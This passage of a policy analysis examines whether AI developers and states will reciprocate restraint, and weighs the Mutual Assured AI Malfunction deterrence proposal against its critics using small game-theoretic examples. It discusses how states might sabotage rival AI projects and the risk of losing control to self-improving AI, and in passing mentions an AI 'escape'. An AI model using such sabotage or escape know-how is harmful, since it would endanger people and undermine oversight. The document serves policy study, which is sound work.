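Google has not slowed its releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei, reports that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. Google says Neon ranks first on an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei most wants to slow.

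Google could still be open to restraint despite its releases, because a release shows only that a company finished a model, and most of the training may have taken place months earlier. Anthropic also announced two models in November while it was delaying its next one. But Google's releases give OpenAI and Anthropic no reason to believe that Google will join them, so each may have to keep racing against Google even if it trusts the other.

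Google, Meta and xAI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Altman says in Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* that Pachocki's proposal could further the accord's goal of common safety standards. The accord relies on self-regulation, and President Trump called it "morally binding", so a company's signature is only slightly stronger evidence of restraint than a speech.

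### Reactions in China

China's public reaction was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and a plan to contain China. The ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI, and Xi Jinping has called for a global framework to govern it, but neither offered to slow Chinese development.

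The reaction is poor evidence of how China would respond to restraint, because Amodei's essay combined restraint with pressure. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay asked Washington to keep its chip controls and called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. Osgood's strategy of graduated steps would have required a concession that China could recognise as one, and then an invitation to match it.

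No Chinese company is part of the American arrangements, including the White House accord, which six companies signed. Hindustan Times doubts whether developers of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, would accept a shared limit on perplexity. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argues that restrictions will be hard to sustain until China, the United States and the main developers negotiate together. He says slowing down only works for those who believe "the other guy" will do it too. The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI, which does not yet commit either of them to restraint.

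### When a laggard will accept a bargain

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines a bargain that needs no outside enforcer. The laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of research, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to pursue them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, partly because of American security guarantees. Critics argue that civilian help has sometimes spread the knowledge needed for weapons.

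The model has two rivals whose knowledge grows randomly as they do research. Small advances bring immediate benefits but sometimes cause accidents that harm both. The first to develop "transformative" AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In the basic version, each side sees everything the other does.

When both the prize and the benefits of small advances are large, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose racing is worth 5 to the laggard in ordinary benefits, plus 100 times its chance of winning. If the laggard wins, the leader loses 100. Everything the leader could share is worth 30 to the laggard, and when the leader shares, it loses half as much as the laggard gains.

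| Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (small gap) | 45 | No bargain, because the leader can offer only 30 |
| 20% (medium gap) | 25 | A bargain costs the leader at least 12.5 and saves it an expected loss of 20 |
| 2% (large gap) | 7 | No bargain, because it would cost the leader at least 3.5 to avoid an expected loss of 2 |

When the laggard is far behind the leader, it keeps developing AI for the ordinary benefits. If those benefits were small enough, the laggard would have little reason to compete, and the leader could persuade it to stay out. A large gap would then make a race easier to avoid.

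A leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing discoveries, even when offering money would fail. If the leader paid the laggard to stop, the leader would draw further ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the payments would then end. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse. If the leader shares discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

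A Chinese lag of six to eight months could fall in the range where a bargain is possible, but nobody knows how to convert months into the model's terms. The United States is restricting China's access to chips and American AI models, which is nearly the opposite of the policy the model supports. The gaps among the leading American companies may be too small for any of them to give up. The model also assumes that both sides agree on what counts as a unit of research, and Pachocki's measure could eventually help them agree.

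### Promises with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues study safety promises that developers are free to refuse. In their model, a safe developer takes precautions that reduce its payoff and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and advances at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner suffers a disaster with probability *r* and loses everything. Developers tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs.

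If *s* is 1.5 and *r* is 50%, the prize per unit of time, ignoring smaller gains and costs along the way, is as follows:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.75 |
| A is unsafe | 0.75, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here, but copying favours safe development only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and they end up ignoring precautions even though all of them would gain from taking them. Below 33%, everyone does better by taking the risk, so a rule that punished all unsafe development would do harm.

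Han and colleagues therefore let two developers promise each other to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and those who refuse face no penalty. A developer that breaks its promise is slowed down. In one example, its speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5, while a rival that enforces the penalty slows from 1 to 0.7 and still finishes first. They find that such promises make development much safer in the middle range than punishment alone does, without suppressing useful risks in the lower range.

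The result supports conditional promises more than unilateral restraint. A developer that is safe whatever its rival does still gets 0 against an unsafe one. The model assumes that everyone can detect a broken promise and that someone can slow down the cheater, but the White House accord has no legal force, and Altman and Brockman propose no penalty. The model is meant for a short race to dominate a market, where a disaster ruins only the reckless winner. If a disaster would kill everyone, developers would be less tempted to be reckless, but a careful developer would also die in a disaster its rival caused.

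### What would show reciprocation by mid-2027

The clearest sign that rivals are answering restraint with restraint would be a second leading developer delaying a major training run by several weeks without having had an accident of its own. It should announce the original and new dates in advance, and outside evaluators should confirm both. A delay after another escape would not count. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January 2027 and no rival has made a comparable delay by the end of June, Anthropic's six-week delay will have prompted little restraint from others.

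OpenAI's promise on evaluators will be easier to judge. By mid-2027 it should have named evaluators who have employee-like access and can publish their findings without its approval. A similar arrangement at Google would be stronger evidence, because Google has done less so far to suggest it wants to slow down.

Pachocki's proposal will become a commitment if at least two developers agree on a numerical limit and on a way to compare their scores. Even then, agreeing to a limit that no developer is close to reaching would be little evidence of restraint. A developer would give stronger evidence by stopping when its model was near the limit and it had not yet met the monitoring milestone.

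The best evidence that China was answering restraint with restraint would be a separate, voluntary step by its government or a leading company, such as holding back a powerful open-weight model for safety testing and letting foreign experts see the results. A delay caused by a chip shortage would look similar from outside, so the developer would need to show that it had the computing power to go ahead. A new American law would also slow developers without showing that any of them had responded to another's restraint, though it might make such a response less necessary.

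## The case that a threat of sabotage can hold rivals in check

If a rival does not match a state's restraint, the state can still threaten to disable the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will threaten one another in this way whether or not anyone plans it, and that the threats could keep all of them from rushing to superintelligence. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data-labelling company Scale AI at the time.

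MAIM is the part of their strategy that deals with rival superpowers. The other two parts are nonproliferation (keeping AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists and rogue governments) and competitiveness (including making more AI chips in the United States). In *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes the paper as "a call to action" for policymakers. But the paper does not urge anyone to attack a rival's AI project.

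### Why a bid for dominance would fail

The argument starts from the claim that if state A tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, it puts rival state B's survival at risk, whether or not A can control the AI. If A succeeds and keeps control, it may soon have weapons that could defeat even B's nuclear deterrent, and B cannot be sure that A won't use them. If A loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including B.

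B therefore has a reason to act even if it trusts A's intentions. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will lose control, and a 40% chance that A will dominate B if it keeps control. The total risk to B is 58% (30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%). If A convinced B that it would never dominate anyone, the risk would still be 30%. The reassurances that Patell and Guest propose cannot remove B's fear that A will lose control.

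B also cannot count on catching up later. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the decisive leap to come from an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement without people. In their example, a recursion that made research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year. If A started six months before B, it would make five years' worth of progress at the old rate before B began.

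According to the paper, large AI projects are easy to disrupt because they depend on huge data centres, a fragile supply chain for chips, and companies whose security is often lax. B could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physically attack data centres or threaten something else that A values. A could put its data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that these would take three to five times as long to build, and A would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal employees.

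A can foresee this, and if it expects B to disable the project before it succeeds, it does better not to start. This is mainly deterrence by denial, so with the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, A is deterred once it thinks the project is more likely than not to fail. B faces the same threat from A, and neither has to trust the other or sign anything. Critics doubt several of these steps, especially that B would notice the project in time and could stop it without starting a war.

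### A default that needs upkeep

The paper claims both that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers and that they can make the standoff stable if they work at it. The critic Jason Ross Arnold sums this up in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, writing that MAIM "emerges naturally, but requires maintenance".

The first claim has some historical support, since states have sabotaged weapons projects that frightened them. Barnett and Scher cite American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea are much weaker than the United States, so these cases provide little evidence about whether one superpower would do the same to another.

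Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report by a former Obama-era national security adviser who wants the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development and to consider strikes on Chinese data centres. The proposal is not government policy.

No government has openly disabled a rival's project to keep it from reaching superintelligence, although American companies say they are trying to build it. This could mean that the first claim is wrong, or that nobody has yet come close enough to provoke an attack. A recursion would need AI to do all of the research, and Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's. Sabotage might also have happened in secret.

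The second claim rests on an analogy with nuclear weapons. Deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union arose without a plan, but the two governments later had to protect it. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they limited their own missile defences, because a side that felt safe behind its defences might have been tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to protect MAIM:

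| Measure | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Spell out the escalation ladder, and make sure each side knows that the other is ready to use sabotage | A state mistaking limited sabotage for the start of a war |
| Agree not to harden large data centres | Fear that a project will soon be out of reach, which could provoke an early attack |
| Improve the ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack | A state using missiles because it has no milder option |
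| Build large data centres far from cities | Civilian deaths if a physical attack does happen |
| Allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules | Attacks on data centres that merely serve consumers, and leaks of secrets to inspectors |
| Stop the smuggling of AI chips | Dangerous projects run by extremists or rogue regimes that threats might not deter |

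A state can take some of these steps alone, such as building its data centres in remote places, improving its cyber forces and announcing how it would respond to a threatening project. But inspections and a ban on hardening require both sides to cooperate, so the most stable version of MAIM requires some agreement between rivals, which the basic version does not.

The measures can also work against each other. If A gets better at cyberattacks, B has more reason to harden its data centres. Weak security also lets in thieves as well as rival governments. Barnett and Scher think a standoff largely requires security that is good enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but poor enough for states to spy on and sabotage each other. A company can't easily aim for that level, because it doesn't know in advance who will attack it.

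### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Both arrangements require each side to remain vulnerable. But MAIM involves disabling a rival's project before it succeeds, which takes away a capability, while MAD involves threatening to destroy the rival's society in retaliation for an attack. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja compare disabling a project in this way to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

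The smaller threat, sabotage, is easier to believe. A government might hesitate to kill millions of people, especially if its own people would die too, but governments have carried out sabotage many times. But a smaller threat has to be more likely to work, as in the earlier comparison of denial and punishment.

Timing is harder under MAIM than under nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to respond, because some of its weapons will survive, for example on submarines. Under MAIM, a state has to see the danger and act before its rival's project is finished, because it might be unable to respond once the rival has superintelligence.

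MAIM is less demanding than MAD in other ways. A nuclear power must know who attacked it before it retaliates, but sabotage can stop an AI project even if the project's owners never learn why it failed. A single nuclear exchange would mean that MAD had failed, but MAIM could survive several acts of sabotage, as long as they did not lead to war and nobody won a race to superintelligence.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth doubts that the stability of the Cold War will carry over to AI. He attributes that stability to the superpowers playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but thinks the AI race is more like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both crash. He also borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would light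 a match on purpose, but every provocation makes an accident more likely.

Kluth is writing about the race as a whole, not MAIM. A defender of MAIM could reply that sabotage lets a state stop a rival's car before the crash. But in Chicken, a driver can also gain by convincing the other that he can't swerve, and a state that buried its data centres and ignored all warnings would be doing much the same.

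### The defence of September 2025

Six months after the paper appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the main criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They published the essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. The magazine also published Arnold's critique. Khoja has said the essay perhaps makes a better case for AI deterrence than the paper did.

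They accept several of the critics' points. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead a state to attack too early or by mistake. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Most governments don't yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. And if a state threatened to respond to something as vague as "AGI", its rivals wouldn't know what to avoid.

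But Hendrycks and Khoja blame the first two dangers on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. In their view, rivals that fear for their survival will consider sabotage anyway, and MAIM's escalation ladders and inspections make that less dangerous. They also expect opinion about superintelligence to change as officials come to understand it, and point out that the idea of MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930.

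They reject most of the other criticisms:

- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one.
- Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that governments would have the foresight to act. The reply is that intelligence agencies and cyber forces spy on rivals and prepare attacks even when much less is at stake.
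- Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a rival's attempt to gain total power.
- Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of MAD. The reply is that sabotage meant to stop a project in advance needs neither.
- Several critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja name a fully autonomous recursion as one, and argue that deterrence can work even when a line is somewhat vague.

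The second of these replies is only partly convincing. Cyber forces routinely prepare attacks, but political leaders decide whether to carry one out against a nuclear power, and they may hesitate. The evidence for the last reply is weak. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone.

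Rehman and colleagues also raise a harder problem. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may have little to lose by racing. The earlier example of denial avoided this problem because a failed project left B with 2, one point less than joint restraint. If failure instead leaves B with 3, the same as joint restraint, racing is worth 4 − *q*, where *q* is the chance of failure. That is more than 3 unless failure is certain, so the threat does not deter B.

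Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Such a rival would have to divert money from research to protection. If other states threatened to disrupt a recursion more severely than slower kinds of research, the rival would also have a reason to choose the slower kinds. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate after several warnings, the others would know that it was hostile. They could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which the essay leaves undefined.

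In the example, the first two points make racing worse for B, so a failed project again leaves it worse off than restraint would, which answers part of the objection. The point about hostility is weaker, because a state might harden its data centres against thieves or out of fear of attack. Its rivals could then mistake a precaution for aggression, which is the security dilemma again.

The essay keeps the core of the proposal but presents it more modestly. Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison with MAD a teaching aid and base their argument on features of AI. They distinguish minimal forms of MAIM, which need no new treaty, from more stable ones that include verification and enforcement. They also describe MAIM as temporary, needed only to prevent a dangerous race "for some years" until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify more reliably.

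### Wang's statement of November 2026

Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In a November 2026 post, which TheWrap covered in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of self-improving AI without any constraints. He also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable.

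His warning supports one of MAIM's premises, that a rival has reason to fear an AI project even if its owners mean no harm, but it isn't a defence of MAIM itself. In the passages TheWrap quotes, Wang doesn't mention sabotage or deterrence between states. He asks the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants all developers to devote most of their computing power to serving customers, not to recursive self-improvement.

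The statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang gave "no hint of what alternative he has in mind" and did not say Meta would slow down, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang now runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, the kind of project a rival government might one day want to disable.

### Better than the alternatives

Supporters of MAIM need only show that it is safer than the other options. Hendrycks and colleagues reject three. The first is to leave AI developers alone, which would do nothing to stop dangerous models from spreading. The second is a voluntary moratorium that begins when AI shows dangerous abilities. They expect it to fail because militaries want those abilities and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. The third is a national project to build superintelligence first, which they think a rival would try to disable.

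*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also prefers deterrence to a race, noting that a state in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

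Even a standoff that will probably break down could be safer than an open race, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 40% in an open race, 5% in a standoff that holds, and 60% in one that breaks down. A standoff with a 70% chance of holding then has a total risk of 21.5%, a little over half that of the race, and any chance of holding above 36% makes it safer than the race. If a breakdown were nearly always fatal, with a risk of 90%, the standoff would need about a 59% chance of holding to match the race.

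Now suppose a treaty would be as safe as a working standoff, but there is only a 10% chance that rivals will sign and keep one. If they race otherwise, relying on a treaty carries a 36.5% risk. The treaty becomes the better choice only when its chance of success is above about 53%.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, think the real chance is very low. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview from October 2026, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty between the United States and China a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. A less formal agreement between the two presidents would not need Senate approval, but a later president could abandon it more easily.

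The comparison depends heavily on whether MAIM is the default. If states will threaten sabotage anyway, the choice is whether to manage the standoff, and the case for managing it is strong. If they wouldn't, encouraging them to prepare attacks on each other's data centres adds a danger that an open race might not have.

### A possible stage on the way to a halt

Barnett and Scher, who prefer an agreed halt, still see some merit in a threat of sabotage. They rate four possible futures by how much of each risk they carry. "Light touch" is a world like today's, in which governments mostly leave companies alone, and "lock-in" means that bad values or a lasting tyranny become permanent:

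| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, not measurements. They rate a threat of sabotage as better than a national project on two risks and no worse on the others. They also rate it as less likely than today's light-touch approach to lead to misuse or loss of control, but more likely to lead to war. That trade could be acceptable to someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone, but not to someone who mainly fears nuclear war.

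Barnett and Scher also think a standoff could gradually turn into a halt, because the two need similar tools. Each side wants to know what the other is doing, so both might agree to track AI chips and not to hide data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They might then dismantle some chips or factories to lengthen breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability in secret. Countries have destroyed weapons by agreement, including warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. By that stage, both sides could monitor and stop each other's AI development, which is most of what an agreed halt requires.

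Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that wary states won't accept a halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and that states won't build the means to do so without a pressing reason. In their view, a threat of sabotage gives states that reason, and it can also put pressure on a state that refuses to negotiate.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that the standoff could give way to a slow recursion under international supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. Barnett and Scher instead want development to stop until scientists understand AI well enough to continue safely, which could take decades. They warn that the United States and China might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons even if neither feared domination by the other, so a standoff that rested only on that fear would end too early for them.

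Rivals may need a shock to move from a standoff to a halt. The Harris brothers expect a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi together to negotiate a slowdown. Jeremie Harris imagines, for example, a month-long power failure that kills two million people. The United States would then have to verify that China had stopped, and he says the technology to do this does not yet exist. The brothers therefore want the United States to prepare ways of enforcing a deal before such an accident happens.

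## The case that a threat of sabotage fails or leads to war

A threat of sabotage may be too weak to stop a rival that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, or it may frighten the rival into the war that MAIM's supporters want to prevent. The first failure can lead to the second, because a state that finds sabotage too weak will be tempted to threaten something worse.

### What deterrence needs

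In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He draws them partly from the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND. MAIM clearly meets none of them:

| Condition | How well MAIM meets it |
|---|---|
| A rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because a rival can approach it in many small steps |
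| The other side can monitor the red line | Poorly, because even developers struggle to predict what a new model can do |
| The other side can state the red line clearly | Poorly, because AI takes over research gradually |
| The threatening state is able to act | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays a project |
| The threatening state is willing to act | Uncertain for open attacks, though an escalation ladder could help to show resolve |
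| The threat outweighs what the rival could gain | Doubtful, unless the threat extends beyond the AI project |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Partly, because leaders often avoid risks but may accept them out of fear or ambition |

Abecassis considers the red lines the main problem. Dan Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs. By then a project might be very close to superintelligence, so rivals would be responding "as late in the game as one could possibly react". An earlier line would also catch many projects that aren't dangerous. For example, a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so a state could hardly forbid improvements in AI research ability without also forbidding improvements in programming.

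Abecassis also finds MAIM's argument circular. Its supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But the threat works only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it may need the inspections to do that. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist such blackmail.

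Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They think espionage is enough at first, and that inspections could eventually support earlier and more precise red lines. This resolves the circularity only if spies can see enough to make the first threats believable.

Denial is harder when the prize is larger, because sabotage must be more likely to succeed to deter a rival. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, B valued racing alone at 4, joint restraint at 3 and a failed project at 2, so sabotage deterred B if it had a more than 50% chance of success. If B expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance and therefore values racing alone at 12, that chance must be above 90%. If B values it at 102, the chance must be above 99%.

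Abecassis doubts that sabotage can be so reliable. In two series of tabletop exercises about AI, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept developing AI at a slower pace. He has not seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, stopped development, though he admits the sample is small.

A state that can't rely on denial has to turn to punishment. With a prize of 12, a penalty of 20 would deter B if B thought the chance of suffering it was more than 45%. But a penalty that large would probably mean attacks on targets outside the AI industry, which are much more likely to start a war.

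As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even if it only makes racing slower and more expensive. This is a weaker claim than the original one. The tabletop games also ended with slower racing, but the two sides were continually attacking each other, which is a poor kind of stability.

Abecassis proposes drawing the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of enough computing power to train a leading model. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and a state would have more time to respond. Deterrence would then prevent advanced AI altogether, so everyone would have to wait for its benefits. He also suggests research on combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share those benefits.

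This would be a big change, because American and Chinese companies already own the chips and data centres that such a line would forbid. Each government would have to threaten force over something its own companies do every day. An agreement could make the line look less arbitrary. According to MIRI's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But that version of deterrence needs a treaty, unlike the simplest form of MAIM.

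### Why a state might not carry out its threat

Much of MAIM's appeal comes from its resemblance to nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of nuclear deterrence to seven features. A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who is responsible. The victim's own weapons are likely to survive, and its retaliation is likely to succeed. Nuclear weapons don't escape human control by themselves, and everyone understands the situation. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and that it is uncertain whether MAIM has the other three features.

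Some of these objections don't apply to MAIM. As one reader commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, it partly discusses AI systems attacking countries, whereas MAIM involves countries attacking AI projects. And as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, sabotage can stop a project without being attributed or provoking retaliation. But the lack of red lines and the lack of shared understanding are still serious problems, because a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

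Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that a state can also deter sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Suppose B thinks A's project has a 30% chance of letting A dominate B, and that sabotage would cut this to 10%. If B would lose 100 from domination, sabotage reduces its expected loss by 20. If B would lose 500 from a nuclear war, sabotage is worthwhile only if it has less than a 4% chance of causing one. A can therefore protect its project by making retaliation seem slightly more likely.

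The defenders' best reply is that B will accept more risk as the danger grows. If the chance of domination rises to 80% and sabotage could still cut it to 20%, B should act even if there is almost a 12% chance of nuclear war. This makes the threat easier to believe, but only near the end of the race, when B has the least time to check its facts and any mild measures may already have failed.

Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this. It could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its data centres, and hide its progress so that China would not know when or where to strike. They call this risky, but it would keep an American victory possible, and they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The commenter who defended MAIM calls such threats of retaliation "effective hardening" and agrees that they are plausible, though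 destabilising.

Governments may also fail to act because firing missiles at a data centre would be an extraordinary response to a normal activity like training an AI model. A leader would have to be very confident that superintelligence was near and would be decisive before treating a training run as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, but until they do, a state could go beyond what its rivals say they will tolerate without believing that anyone would respond.

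Domestic politics could also distort the response. If an American president slowed AI development because China had threatened to sabotage it, opponents could call this giving in to blackmail, even if the deal was a good one. Abecassis adds that a government may let private companies race ahead because it fears that interfering at all would hurt its chance of winning.

### A hair-trigger standoff

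Critics at RAND worry more that a state would carry out its threat too soon. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM the month it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr summarises their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one.

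The number of targets depends on the attacker's goal. Destroying a country's AI industry might mean hitting hundreds of sites, but MAIM's supporters want only to disrupt a recursion, which they expect to need enormous computing power in a few places.

The objection about timing is harder to answer. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block every later attack. The threat of sabotage would then stop working just when the danger was greatest, so a rival could not safely wait for better evidence. Rehman and colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

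Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger, not MAIM. Mazarr answers that MAIM rewards a state for striking first, which reverses the logic of the Cold War, when a first striker had little to gain because nuclear retaliation was certain.

### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

Political scientists were studying this pressure to strike early long before MAIM. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there is usually a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause a war even when both sides know all the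 relevant facts.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods. A's AI project will make A so powerful that B will have no leverage in the second period. If B attacks now, it has a 70% chance of winning the whole stake in both periods, and it loses 0.2 from the war either way. Attacking is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to B.

The most A can give B in peace is the whole stake in the first period, which is worth 1. A can also promise B a share of the second period, but B knows that A will be able to keep everything by then. Attacking is worth 1.2 to B, which is more than 1, so B attacks and no bargain can prevent it.

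This result is bad for both. If A also loses 0.2 in the war, it can expect only 0.4 from fighting. Suppose A could bind itself to give B 0.3 in the second period, on top of the whole stake in the first. B would then get 1.3 from peace and A would get 0.7, so both would do better than in a war. Commitments that a later government can't easily undo, such as the chip escrow that Patell and Guest suggest, are meant to make such a promise believable.

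Now suppose B's chance of winning is only 50%. Attacking is then worth 0.8 to B, so A could avoid war by giving B 0.9 in the first period and keeping the rest. B prefers this to war, and so does A, which gets 1.1 in total instead of 0.8. With a cost of 0.2, war is unavoidable only when B's chance of winning is above 60%.

The damage from war matters as well. Even with a 70% chance of winning, B would prefer the best peaceful offer if the damage it suffered in a war exceeded 0.4, and a war between nuclear powers could do far more damage than that. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in 1949, although it could see that its nuclear monopoly would end. It had few bombs in the first years after the war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The United States would have suffered heavy losses in a preventive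 war and might not have won it.

How well the example fits AI depends mainly on how suddenly power would shift. If A gained strength slowly, B would still have some leverage in each period, and A would have to keep treating B reasonably well. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces sudden, total defeat. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese officials also see the competition as gradual.

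*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It divides AI progress into numbered levels and argues that a country with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15, but not one with level 29. A country that fell behind could stay close by stealing the leader's model.

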